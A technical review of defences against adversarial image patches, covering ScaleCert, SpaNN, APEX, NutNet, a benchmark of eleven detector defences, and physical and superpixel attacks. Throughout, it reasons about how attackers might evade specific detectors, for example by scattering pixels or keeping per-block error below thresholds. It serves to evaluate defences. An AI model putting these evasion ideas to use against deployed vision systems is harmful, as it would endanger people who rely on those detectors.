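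More varied training data seems to help in general. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that its new dataset, with a wider range of patches, can improve the average precision of existing defences by 15.09%. That result is for object detectors, whereas IAP attacks classifiers.

Another option is to make the attacked model more robust, so that the patch doesn't need to be detected. *PBCAT* (2025) trains object detectors on images that combine small adversarial patches with faint changes to the whole picture. IAP falls between these two kinds of change because it makes faint changes within one large square.

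## SpaNN and defences that look for a patch's influence

An attacker can make a patch resemble its surroundings, as Dutta and Zhang did with IAP, but the patch must still change what the attacked model computes. Several defences therefore examine activations, the numbers that a network's neurons pass to the next layer. In a convolutional network, each neuron in the first layer responds to a small area of the image, so a high activation there can be traced to the part of the image that caused it.

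### ScaleCert and the price of hiding

Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued in *ScaleCert* that a patch cannot evade such a defence without losing its effect. A network normally recognises an object by combining evidence from the whole image over many layers. A patch covers only a few per cent of the pixels, so to outweigh that evidence it has to produce very high activations in the first layer, which expose it. If the activations are weaker, the patch's influence fades through the later layers and barely changes the prediction.

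The first layer applies many filters at each position. Han and colleagues added up the activations at each position, treated the total as one neuron, and picked the 200 highest in each image. In about 75% of the images with their patch, these neurons formed a single cluster. More than 75% of the clean images had over three clusters. Removing the concentrated neurons restored the correct label in many patched images and seldom changed the label of a clean one.

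They tested the dilemma with an adaptive attack on ResNet-50, using one "toaster" patch for all images. Training minimised

loss = −log(probability of "toaster") + α × sum of first-layer activations

As α rose from 0 to 0.01, the detection rate fell to 82.1% and the attack success rate fell to 7.9%, so the patch became nearly ineffective while the detector still worked in most cases.

The 82.1% probably overstates the share of patches that the patch detector found, because it also counts clean images that passed correctly. If half the test images were clean and all of them passed, the patch detector would have found only 64.2% of the patches. The attack's penalty was also blunt, because it lowered the total activation, while the patch detector in this test flagged windows in which more than 90% of the neurons were among the strongest. An attacker who targeted that rule could try to keep a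 fifth of the neurons in each window weak and leave the others strong.

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, found a similar link between activation and damage. They trained patches on a weighted mix of two goals, fooling the model and keeping its activations low. The more weight they put on low activations, the less harm the patches did.

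The low Grad-CAM scores of some earlier patches are consistent with this, since Grad-CAM uses a late layer. Han and colleagues avoid late layers because clean images also have concentrated regions there, usually on the object.

### Many weak places, or many strong ones far apart

The dilemma is convincing for one small, compact patch, but much less so when the influence comes from many places. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, many small changes add up to a large effect. An attacker who spreads a fixed effect over all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, instead of the 1,505 in a 3% patch, can make each change about 33 times smaller, so no neuron in the first layer needs an unusual activation. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), which studies models that rank images, similarly explains that its defence gives the network smaller first-layer weights, so many small changes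 add up to less.

IAP lies between these extremes. Its square covers 7,056 pixels, nearly five times as many as a 3% patch, and changes each only moderately. IAP could therefore produce much weaker first-layer activations than the toaster patch, though nobody has tested it against ScaleCert.

An attacker can also evade detection by scattering the pixels, because the activations can stay strong as long as they are far apart. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) says physical attacks are easy to detect because they are confined to one place, which concentrates the most influential features. When Hayes scattered the pixels, his defence stopped hardly any of the attacks, and they succeeded somewhat more often than before. His defence uses a saliency map rather than a first-layer feature map, so the result may not carry over to detectors that use the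 latter.

Rossolini and colleagues' over-activation defence, Z-Mask, probably has the same weakness. It measures how far each activation lies above its normal level on clean images, then averages the results over smaller and smaller windows to remove isolated points. With object detectors, the smallest window for early layers is 10 by 10 points, so a lone point 10 standard deviations above normal adds only 0.1 to the window's average. Some earlier patch detectors added up all the activations in one layer. Scattering would not lower that sum, but Rossolini and colleagues warn that relying on a single layer may leave room for adaptive attacks.

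ScaleCert's certificate does not depend on the dilemma. The defence keeps only the strongest 10% to 20% of first-layer neurons and slides an occlusion mask over the parts of the image that feed them. If a clean image keeps its correct label under every such mask, no square patch of the permitted size can cause a wrong label without setting off an alarm. Han and colleagues certified 60.4% of ImageNet images against a 1% patch, compared with 36.3% for the best earlier method of this kind. The proof requires a single mask to hide the whole patch, so it does not cover distributed patches, just as PatchCleanser's proof does not cover DorPatch.

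### How SpaNN reads the first layer

SpaNN is a patch detector built for images that may contain several patches. Like ScaleCert, it uses the first convolutional layer, but it has no fixed rule for which neurons count as strong. As *SpaNN* describes it, the method has five steps:

1. It runs the image through the attacked model and adds up the first-layer activations at each position. The result is a two-dimensional feature map.
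2. It sets 20 thresholds, rising in equal steps from 0 to 0.95 times the highest value in the map. For each threshold, it makes a binary map with ones where the activation reaches the threshold and zeros elsewhere.
3. In each binary map, a clustering method called DBSCAN groups neighbouring ones and discards those outside a dense enough group. With the settings used, a cluster needs at least four.
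4. It records four numbers for each map: how many clusters there are, the average distance between points in the same cluster, how much that distance varies between clusters, and how many ones the map contains.
5. Plotted against the threshold, each of these numbers forms a curve. A small neural network takes the four curves and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a patch.

The curves differ because the number of ones tends to drop at lower thresholds in attacked images than in clean images. This is probably because the patch raises the highest value in the map, so values elsewhere are a smaller fraction of that maximum.

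A patch detector with one threshold is easier to evade than SpaNN. If the detector only counts the neurons that reach half the maximum, an attacker can train a patch that makes this count look normal, even if the counts at 40% and 70% of the maximum are far from normal. Against SpaNN, the patch would have to look normal at all 20 thresholds and on all four measures. SpaNN still applies a cut-off to its final score, which an attacker can try to get past, but doing so means changing the overall pattern of activations.

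SpaNN takes no more computation when there are more patches, because it runs the attacked model once and clusters a fixed number of maps, without searching possible patch locations. PatchCleanser needs a number of mask combinations that grows rapidly with the number of patches. SpaNN's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds, and 10 thresholds give most of the accuracy of 20.

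### Results with one, two and four patches

The tests used YOLOv2 for object detection and ResNet-50 for classification. SpaNN's network trained only on clean images and images with a single patch. For ImageNet, the training set was 2% of the 50,000 validation images.

The table shows detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50%. The table includes only attacks that changed the model's output. Themis, one of the comparison methods, looks for a window full of strong first-layer neurons, covers it, and raises an alarm if the output changes.

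| Images | Patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA Person | 1 | 90.15% | 87.88% | 68.94% | 65.91% |
| INRIA Person | 2 | 95.08% | 92.62% | 62.30% | 70.49% |
| VOC 2007 | 1 | 86.13% | 80.45% | 65.15% | 56.68% |
| VOC 2007 | 2 | 91.15% | 83.52% | 62.26% | 65.07% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 96.66% | 97.66% | 89.07% | 69.82% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 96.64% | 63.90% | 82.98% | 75.84% |
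| ImageNet | 4 | 97.33% | 57.79% | 80.01% | 88.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.76% | 95.01% | 90.20% | 75.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98.84% | 79.59% | 81.00% | 82.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 99.76% | 69.16% | 61.95% | 93.43% |

SpaNN's accuracy was at least 86.13% for object detection and 96.64% for classification, and it barely fell, and sometimes rose, as patches were added. Themis's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 97.66% with one patch to 63.90% with two. Themis covers one window at a time, so when it covers one patch, the other can keep the label wrong, and Themis detects no change in the label.

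*SpaNN* also reports gains over the best earlier method of up to 11 percentage points for object detection and 27 for classification. Both maximums come from attacks that failed to change the model's output. Jedi and Themis, as set up for this test, raise an alarm only if covering the patch changes the output, so they tend to miss failed patches. Detecting failed attacks is useful as a warning but prevents no errors. On successful attacks, SpaNN's largest leads were about 8 points for object detection and 16 for classification.

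The INRIA results also come from few images. The test patch fooled YOLOv2 on about 23% of the 288 photographs, which leaves 66 attacked images and their 66 clean versions. SpaNN's lead over Themis in the first row is three images.

### Do the results reach pixel-sparse attacks?

The patches in these tests were large. For object detection, a single patch covered 20% of the box around the object, and two patches covered 10% each. On ImageNet, each patch was 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, so four covered about 8%. Sparse-RS needs only 50 pixels to fool ResNet-50 on most images, about a twentieth as many as the smallest ImageNet attack in these tests, and DorPatch uses about 30 separate pieces. The results support SpaNN against a few solid patches, but they provide little evidence about pixel-sparse attacks or patches in dozens of pieces.

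Scattering a patch's pixels may not hide them from SpaNN, even though its clustering step discards isolated neurons much as Jedi deletes scattered high-entropy areas. The first layer of ResNet-50 uses 7-by-7-pixel filters and moves them two pixels at a time, so even an isolated pixel affects a block of 9 to 16 neighbouring neurons. Fifty pixels spread far apart affect between 450 and 800 neurons, while a solid 32-by-32 square affects 361. If the scattered pixels produce strong activations, the binary maps could contain dozens of small clusters. The total number of ones would rise too, since SpaNN counts even those that DBSCAN discards.

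Curves like these would differ from those of clean images, but also from those of the compact patches in SpaNN's training set, so the network's output is hard to predict. A second version of SpaNN might handle them better because it needs no example patches, and its network learns to tell the curves of clean images from random curves. With 20 thresholds, this version correctly classified 93.78% of ImageNet images with one patch or none, compared with 96.62% for the ordinary version. The gap was wider on VOC 2007, where the figures were 84.17% and 95.67%.

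A low-visibility patch like IAP's may be harder to detect. If it doesn't raise the highest activation in the map, activations in the rest of the picture stay at their usual fraction of the maximum, and the curves might barely change.

### The adaptive attack on SpaNN

To test an attacker who knows about SpaNN, the developers trained patches with the loss

(1 − γ) × ordinary attack loss + γ × SpaNN's score

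They tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and trained five patches for each. Higher values made the patches harder to detect, but the patches' success against the undefended YOLOv2 fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. Han and colleagues found the same trade-off. Patches trained against SpaNN also evaded Jedi and Themis, and NAPGuard's detection rate dropped sharply at the highest γ.

The test covered only single patches on INRIA, each 20% of the object's box. An attacker who can use more pieces has more ways to imitate the curves of a clean image. Thresholds and DBSCAN also provide no useful gradient, and the description of the attack doesn't cover how it handles this. LGS also looked resistant until Chiang and colleagues found a better way to train patches against it.

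SpaNN only detects attacks, and *Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) extends it to repair the image. After an alarm, Saliuitl goes through the thresholds from high to low. At each one, it fills in the parts of the image that correspond to neurons above the threshold and runs the model again. For a classifier, it stops when the label changes or when the repair would cover at least half the image. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested it on single, double, quadruple and triangular patches. Compared with other defences that lost the same share of correct predictions on clean images, its recovery rate on attacked images was up to 97.81 percentage points higher for classification and up to 42.63 points higher for object detection.

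Saliuitl's stopping rule could be a weakness against a distributed patch. If the first repair removes only some of the pieces and changes the label from one wrong answer to another, Saliuitl stops.

### APEX: two heat maps of the image itself

SpaNN's network needs retraining for each attacked model and type of image. APEX, a 2026 defence for object detectors described in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, avoids this by relying mainly on image statistics. Wang, Ni and colleagues designed it to find patches that other patch detectors tend to miss, including very small ones and ones that resemble the background.

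APEX's first step uses the patch's effect on the attacked model. A patch that hides a person usually pushes the model's confidence below the normal cut-off of about 0.5, but rarely to zero. APEX therefore lowers the cut-off to 0.1, crops the image to the boxes the model now detects, and searches each crop separately. A small patch takes up more of a crop than of the whole image, so the background is less likely to obscure it.

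APEX then makes two heat maps of each crop. One, the blur map, compares each small block of the blurred image with its neighbours using mutual information. This measures how well the values in one block predict those in another. Wang and colleagues expect it to drop at a patch because the patch doesn't fit its surroundings, but their printed formula makes the map brightest where mutual information is high. When small blocks contain many different values, the estimate is also high even if the blocks are unrelated, because nearly every pair of values occurs just once. The map may therefore respond mostly to busy texture, much as Jedi's entropy does.

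The boundary map marks places where the strength or direction of the image gradient changes abruptly, at three scales. APEX adds the two maps with equal weight, keeps the brightest 15%, and deletes small isolated regions. A segmentation model then divides the image into regions, and APEX treats a region as a patch if more than 70% of it is marked. Another network paints over the patch and a thin margin around it.

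On patches without a natural-looking design, removing the blur map lowered the share found from 82.42% to 61.90%. Removing the boundary map raised the false positive rate from 5.63% to 23.97%.

Wang and colleagues tested APEX with five object detectors and eight attacks. APEX gave the highest mean average precision in 37 of the 40 combinations. On YOLOv3, for example, it raised the score under AdvPatch from 38.51% to 90.23%, while PAD, another defence that combines two heat maps, reached 88.23%. APEX's advantage was larger on patches that look like natural objects. For one flower-shaped design, it located 62.33% of the patches, compared with 39.98% for PAD, 5.68% for Jedi and 1.42% for SAC.

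Even the hard cases in this test differ considerably from pixel-sparse or low-visibility attacks. A "tiny" patch is still a solid region, smaller than the 32 by 32 pixels of a single patch in SpaNN's ImageNet test. To be detected, scattered pixels would have to survive the step that deletes small isolated regions and then cover most of a segment. The test of patches that resemble the background used detailed patches on detailed backgrounds, so it provides little evidence about a faint patch on a smooth surface.

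Wang and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. One reduced the number of boxes the object detector found, another matched the patch's average colour and contrast to its surroundings, and the third did both. APEX restored average precision to slightly below its usual level each time. None of the attacks added a loss aimed at the boundary map.

APEX takes 7 to 9 seconds per image on one GPU. Using eight GPUs in parallel cuts the average to 1.21 seconds, which may be fast enough for stored images but is too slow for a robot or car that has to react to its camera feed.

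### Detect and Suppress: cancelling a patch inside a robot's model

A defence for robots also must not disturb the robot when there is no patch. *Detect and Suppress*, published in October 2026, leaves the camera image unchanged and modifies the internal activations of the model that controls the robot.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations down into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. By switching a patch on and off during practice runs, it finds the feature whose activity most consistently follows the patch. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at one layer, then decides at each step whether a patch is present. If so, the defence changes the activations h at a later layer to

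h′ = h − λzd

where z is how active the feature is, d is its direction in the model's activations, and λ is the strength of the correction. If the probe finds no patch, the activations stay as they are.

The tests used two robot-control models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on ten simulated tasks with 50 starting positions each. The patch either appeared 3 or 10 times per run, for 10 frames each time, or stayed visible throughout. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

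| Model | Patch | No defence | Suppress when detected | Suppress all the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 | 3 appearances | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5 | 10 appearances | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| π0.5 | always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA | none | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
| SmolVLA | 3 appearances | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA | 10 appearances | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
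| SmolVLA | always visible | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Without a patch, suppressing the feature all the time lowered π0.5's performance by about 19 percentage points, more than twice the drop caused by three appearances of the patch. SmolVLA's performance fell by about 22 points. The feature is evidently needed for ordinary work too, so the defence depends on the probe correctly identifying which frames contain a patch. On π0.5, the probe detected 82% to 85% of the frames with a patch and raised a false alarm on fewer than 1% of the others.

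Even so, the gains are small. The largest, from 26.0% to 32.4%, is 32 more successes in 500 runs. On SmolVLA the gains were only five and seven successes, which could be chance, and the defence led to 24 fewer successes when there was no patch.

The defence helped much more against a plain picture of a robot gripper, which nobody had optimised as an attack. Ten appearances of this picture cut π0.5's success to 4.4%, and the defence raised it to 33.6%. However, the probe for this test had been trained on the same picture, and probes detected some kinds of patch far better than others. The one trained on the optimised patch detected every patch of random noise but only 5.74% of plain white patches and 2.17% of black ones. It may have learned to recognise noise, which a low-visibility patch can largely avoid.

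Scattering a patch might be less effective against this probe than against SpaNN or Z-Mask. The probe uses an average over all parts of the input, so it doesn't depend on the patch's influence being in one place. *Detect and Suppress* doesn't test distributed patches or adaptive attacks.

The method fails when the patch stays in view, as a sticker in the robot's workspace usually would. With the patch always visible, the defence lowered π0.5's success from 12.4% to 9.0%. Perfect detection would not help, because the defence would then suppress the feature all the time, which lowered success further, to 7.4%.

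## Eleven defences under one test, and patches seen through a camera

Most papers on patch detectors use their own attacks, images and patch sizes, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues ran 11 defences through the same test. They used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each patch onto 1,000 photographs, for a total of 94,000 images. Most of the patches are meant to hide people from the object detector, and a few are meant to make it detect a person who isn't there. The attacker knows the object detector's parameters but nothing about the defence, except in a separate adaptive test.

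### Scores and running times

The table shows average precision for detecting people with nine of the defences. "Lowest" is the worst result for any one attack on any one object detector. Adyolo is the version of YOLO that also learns to label patches, and Z-Mask is Rossolini and colleagues' over-activation defence.

| Defence | Mean under attack | Lowest under attack | No patch | Time per image |
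|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | – | 92.70% | – |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% | 832 ms |
| Adyolo | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% | 62 ms |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% | 3.4 s |
| Z-Mask | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% | 417 ms |
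| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% | 12.2 s |

The top three defences average within 0.6 points of each other, so the other columns matter more for choosing between them. NutNet has the best worst case and is fast, but it loses about three points on clean images, where NAPGuard loses almost nothing. PAD is far too slow for live video.

Two of the lower scores should be read with caution. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild DIFFender partly from its description because the published code was incomplete. They also changed LGS to cover the areas it flags instead of fading them, so its 71.58% is not a score for the original defence.

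The "lowest" column also leaves out some of the hardest cases. It seems to cover only the eight of 13 attacks that ran on all 11 object detectors, which produced 88 of the 94 patches. Under AdvCloak, a rectangular patch made for only two of the object detectors, SAC scored 4.17% and NutNet 64.14%.

The other two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified and work only under stricter assumptions, so Zheng and colleagues tested them separately with T-SEA's patches. With one patch per person on YOLOv3, they scored 68.50% and 69.16%, compared with 87.42% for NutNet.

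### How the leading defences work

NutNet learns what clean images look like and flags anything else as suspicious. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, divide a 416-by-416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels. A small autoencoder, with about 5,000 parameters, compresses each block and rebuilds it. If the autoencoder trained only on clean blocks, it would learn to copy any input, including a patch. Lin and colleagues therefore paste noise into some training images and train the network to output noise for them, so that it rebuilds unusual inputs poorly.

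NutNet then makes two masks, one of every block whose average reconstruction error exceeds a threshold and one of every pixel whose own error exceeds another threshold. The final occlusion mask contains only the pixels in both, so NutNet does not mask a badly reconstructed pixel in a block whose average error is low.

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for areas that don't belong to the rest of the picture. Like APEX, it adds two heat maps together. One uses mutual information between neighbouring windows. As in APEX, the printed formula oddly makes this map brightest where neighbouring windows predict each other well. For the other map, PAD saves the image again at several JPEG quality settings and measures how much each area changes. A pasted patch usually has a different compression history from the photograph and so changes by a different amount. PAD keeps the brightest fifth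 of the combined map and removes small isolated dots. It then uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, to divide the image into regions, and blacks out any region that is more than half marked.

NAPGuard is an object detector designed to find adversarial patches that look like natural pictures. During training it learns to focus on the features that make patches harmful, and in use it suppresses features that look natural. It outputs rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches, which Zheng and colleagues think explains its weaker results on circular and dog-shaped patches.

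DIFFender gives a diffusion model two text prompts tuned in advance. One helps the model locate the patch, and the other helps it repaint the area.

### Finding the patch and recovering the person

Zheng and colleagues also measured how accurately each defence located the patches. They divided the area shared by the defence's mask and the true patch by the total area the two cover together. NAPGuard scored highest by a wide margin. NutNet's score was only average, yet attackers had the lowest success rate against it.

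The results for AdvPatch show how loosely the two are related:

| Defence | Overlap with the true patch | Average precision for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.89% |
| SAC | 20.92% | 52.37% |
| PAD | 21.35% | 68.36% |
| NutNet | 20.80% | 72.32% |
| NAPGuard | 65.18% | 74.36% |

SAC, PAD and NutNet have almost the same overlap, but their final scores differ by up to 20 points because the overlap measure penalises two very different mistakes equally. Suppose a patch has 1,000 pixels. A defence that covers the whole patch and 4,000 pixels of background has an overlap of 20%. A defence that covers 200 pixels of the patch and nothing else also has an overlap of 20%, but leaves most of the patch in place. PAD tends to cover too much background, while SAC's masks are often too small.

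Lin and colleagues measured only the share of the patch that each defence covered, with no penalty for covering background. On rotated, shrunken and otherwise altered copies of AdvPatch, NutNet covered 97%, SAC 53% and Jedi 39%. This fits the benchmark's finding that NutNet often flags background by mistake. For a defence that covers what it finds, missing part of a patch seems to do more harm than covering some background.

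Even a defence that covers the patch perfectly can't recover what the patch hides. Lin and colleagues enlarged AdvPatch until its height was 0.4 times the diagonal of the person's box. Average precision on YOLOv2 was then 2.3% without a defence and 34.4% with NutNet. A plain grey square of the same size gave 33.4%, so NutNet had removed nearly all of the adversarial effect, and the remaining loss came from the patch blocking the view. The benchmark also found that larger patches were easier to locate but led to lower final scores.

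### Adaptive attacks

For five of the defences, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers. They designed new ones for the others.

| Defence | Result | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | largely unaffected | SAM is complex and gives the attacker no usable gradient |
| Jedi, Z-Mask | held up | lowering a patch's entropy or activations also weakens it |
| DIFFender | less affected than NutNet | randomness in the diffusion model makes the attack hard to train |
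| NAPGuard, Adyolo | more vulnerable | the attacker can follow the defence's gradients |
| LGS | easier to bypass | a smooth patch avoids the sharp changes it looks for |
| SAC | easily bypassed | the attacker can follow the defence's gradients |

The explanation for Jedi and Z-Mask is the most reassuring because it concerns what a patch needs to work, as Han and colleagues argued for first-layer activations. But both defences had low scores before the attack adapted, so an attacker can already do a lot of damage with an ordinary patch and has less need to adapt.

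PAD's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues did not attack SAM directly. SAM gave no usable gradient, so they only optimised the patch to match its surroundings. An attack that used a smooth approximation of SAM, or a search that needs no gradients, might break PAD, just as a better-designed attack broke LGS. DIFFender's randomness is a similar obstacle, which an attacker may be able to reduce by averaging over many runs.

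Lin and colleagues' adaptive attack on NutNet adds the rebuilding error to the loss, with a weight α. On YOLOv2, an ordinary patch left average precision at 31.0% without NutNet and 78.0% with it. With α above 1, average precision was 78.0% without NutNet and 79.6% with it, so the patch had almost stopped working even on the undefended model. With α below 1, it was 52.0% without NutNet and 78.6% with it. Lin and colleagues found that the gradients of the two goals consistently pointed in opposing directions during training, so a step that helped to fool the object detector made the patch harder to rebuild.

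This attack lowers the total rebuilding error, but an attacker only needs to keep each block's error below NutNet's threshold, which would leave more freedom to attack the object detector. The test therefore shows that evading NutNet conflicts with fooling the detector, but it may overstate how much an attacker must give up.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar adaptive attack on SAC with YOLOv3, which left average precision at 43.7%. Ordinary patches had already reduced it to between 45.6% and 48.0% on that model. In their test, SAC failed mainly because it missed patches unlike its training examples, whether or not the attack was adaptive.

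### No sparse or scattered attack among the 13

The benchmark's 13 attacks all use solid areas of colour and texture, and none is pixel-sparse or designed to use a distributed patch. Three are T-SEA with different optimisers, and two are versions of AdvTexture, which makes repeating patterns. The others are AdvPatch, Brown and colleagues' sticker, two kinds of natural-looking patch, two patterns for clothing, a camouflage pattern in the shape of a dog, and a patch that imitates a person.

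The closest test to a distributed patch used one, two or three T-SEA patches. On YOLOv3, going from one patch to three lowered average precision from 32.20% to 27.14% without a defence, from 87.42% to 82.09% with NutNet and from 86.57% to 81.31% with PAD. The drop is about five points in each case, so the extra patches gave the attacker no particular advantage over the defences. Three compact patches are still very different from DorPatch's 30 pieces or hundreds of separate pixels.

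A high score in this benchmark is therefore good evidence that a defence works against solid patches, but little evidence that it works against RPAttack or DorPatch. The leading defences may miss scattered pixels because of how they work. If an attacker changes 3% of an image's pixels, spread evenly, each of NutNet's 169-pixel blocks contains about five changed pixels. Even if the autoencoder gets all five completely wrong and the rest right, the block's average error is only 3% of the maximum. In practice, the changed pixels may also spoil the rebuilding of their neighbours, which would raise the average. PAD would probably discard isolated pixels as dots, and NAPGuard would have to draw boxes round things that look nothing like its training patches. *AntiStyler*, a defence designed for real-time use, masks pixels with a "random" style and then filters out noise, which could also remove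 the traces of scattered pixels.

The test also leaves out low-visibility attacks such as IAP. Its natural-looking patches, which show dogs, are easy to see but look harmless. They got past most defences. SAC's masks overlapped with one of them by only 0.07%, and the largest gains in average precision, from PAD, were 9.67 and 13.36 points. But these patches were also weak attacks, with average precision above 71% without a defence.

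Zheng and colleagues challenge the usual explanation that natural-looking patches escape detection because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. They found that these patches differ little from others in fine detail, but do differ in their overall image statistics, as measured by an image-recognition network. A defence trained on noisy patches may therefore never have seen a patch resembling a dog. If so, more varied training images should help. Retraining on the benchmark's images raised SAC's score under AdvCloak from 4.17% to 71.29%, even though AdvCloak was not among the training patches. Retraining on scattered patches could produce a similar gain, but nobody has yet added them to the benchmark.

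### Printed patches in front of a phone

The benchmark's physical test used 30 of the patches. Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees.

The attacks weakened as the camera moved away, with average precision rising from 60% to 85%. They also weakened in brighter light. Defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, scoring 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The test has 540 frames for 30 patches, or only about 18 frames per patch, so it is better for finding general trends than for ranking the defences.

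Defences that did well on digital images mostly did well here too. The exception was PAD, which several other defences overtook because it often mistook people for patches and covered them. Its JPEG cue may be part of the reason. When an attacker pastes a patch into a file, the patch and the photograph have different compression histories, but a camera captures and compresses a printed patch together with everything around it. Jing and colleagues had noticed that the JPEG cue worked better than the mutual-information cue on digital images but worse on photographs of printed patches.

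Jing and colleagues' own physical results for PAD were much more favourable. On APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of printed patches, PAD cut the attack success rate to 2.27%. Those patches are designed to create false objects, so covering a real person by mistake does not raise the attack success rate. PAD also beat SAC and Jedi on 1,100 photographs of people holding patches, but they did not compare it with NutNet or NAPGuard.

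### What distance does to fine detail

A camera far from a patch cannot record every printed pixel separately. Suppose a patch of 300 by 300 pixels appears in a photograph as 75 by 75. Each pixel in the photograph then averages a group of 4 by 4 patch pixels. If the attacker changes one pixel in a group by 240 brightness steps, the average changes by only 15. A straight line one pixel wide fills a quarter of each group it crosses, so the same change to its pixels moves the average by 60. A solid 8-by-8 block always fills at least one group completely, so that group's average changes by the full 240.

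The loss grows quickly with distance. At three times the distance, an object appears a third as wide, and nine pixels merge into one. Imperfect focus blurs the pattern further. Resizing an image on a computer mixes neighbouring pixels similarly, so the problem also affects digital patches.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, dealt with this loss by making the attack work in larger units. They group the pixels of a patch into superpixels, small areas of a single colour with irregular outlines. A method called SLIC assigns each pixel to the group for which this distance is smallest:

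distance = √(ω × (distance in position)² + (distance in colour)²)

A larger ω makes the groups more compact, but they follow the colours less closely. SLIC then gives every pixel the average colour of its group.

Earlier attacks fixed the groups before training. Bagley and colleagues regroup the pixels at every step, so the outlines can change along with the colours. A pixel is either in a group or not, and this threshold gives no useful gradient, so they assume that a very small change in colour moves no pixel to another group. Changing one pixel in a group of n by a small amount then changes the whole group's colour by 1/n of that amount. In the backward pass, every pixel in the group receives the average of the group's gradients, so the pixels change together. A detail that would help the attack at only one pixel therefore has little influence on the result.

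The patch still needs a fair amount of detail. The attack was weak with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels. It improved sharply at around 1,000, and adding more brought no further gain.

### How much grouping helped

The tests below used YOLOv2 and the INRIA Person test images. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. As in T-SEA's test, the score without a patch is 100%.

| Patch | Average precision |
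|---|---|
| Random colours | 92.23% |
| AdvPatch | 24.97% |
| AdvPatch without its penalty for colours that are hard to print | 44.60% |
| Pixels grouped only after training | 30.64% |
| Superpixel patch, 4,000 groups | 22.23% |
| Superpixel patch, 3,600 groups | 16.28% |

Grouping the pixels after training didn't help, which suggests that the attack has to adapt to the coarser pattern during training. The superpixel patches beat the ordinary AdvPatch by about 3 and 9 points. They also omit the printing penalty, and they beat the AdvPatch version without it by 22 and 28 points.

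Chance may account for some of this. The two superpixel patches used the same settings except for the number of groups, which generally made no difference above 1,000. Yet their scores differ by 6 points, more than the weaker one's 3-point lead over AdvPatch. Bagley and colleagues also tried many combinations of settings for their own method, which gave them more chances to find a strong patch.

Both superpixel patches were stronger than AdvPatch in six of seven cases when tested on object detectors they had not been trained against. The exception was YOLOv5s, where AdvPatch reduced average precision to 33.25% and the superpixel patches reduced it to 37.73% and 44.20%.

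For the camera test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, which kept the pose, position and lighting the same for every patch. From 2 to 9 metres, the superpixel patches lowered YOLOv2's detection score more than AdvPatch did at most distances. All the trained patches tended to weaken as the camera moved back, though with large, irregular jumps. The advantage did not extend to camera tests on unfamiliar object detectors, where the results were too poor to report. Because a screen avoids a printer's colour errors, the test is better for isolating the effects of distance and angle than for predicting how a printed patch would perform.

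### Few pixels or a working print

In a street scene, the printed dots of a pixel-sparse attack have to be large enough for the farthest distance at which the attack is meant to work. A dot that just fills one pixel at 9 metres fills about 3 by 3 pixels at 3 metres, where 50 such dots cover about 450 pixels, so the attack can't be equally sparse at both distances. An attack such as Sparse-RS also picks exact pixels in one finished image, but a small movement of the camera shifts every dot and changes the background around it.

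A printed patch can stay scattered more easily than it can keep a low pixel count, provided that its pieces are big enough. DorPatch's printed pieces worked from less than a metre away, but they were built from 7-by-7-pixel blocks and covered 12% of the picture. Larger pieces may also help the defender, because a filter that deletes single dots could leave them in place for the defence to find.

Attackers who work in front of cameras have more to gain from covering a large area. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a texture for whole garments, trained against three defended models together. In front of a camera, it succeeded 96.06% of the time against the undefended model and more than 64.84% against each of nine defended ones. The idea came from the discovery that enlarging a patch was enough to defeat a defence meant to work at any patch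 size. The defences did better when the person stood side-on to the camera.

Pixel-sparse attacks are better suited to images that the attacker uploads, as Hayes pointed out for scattered pixels, because the attacker can set every value exactly and check the finished file. The attacker loses some of this control if the service shrinks or recompresses uploads before classifying them. An attacker who knows the model's input size can avoid the shrinking by sending an image of that size. Without that knowledge, small blocks would work better than single pixels.

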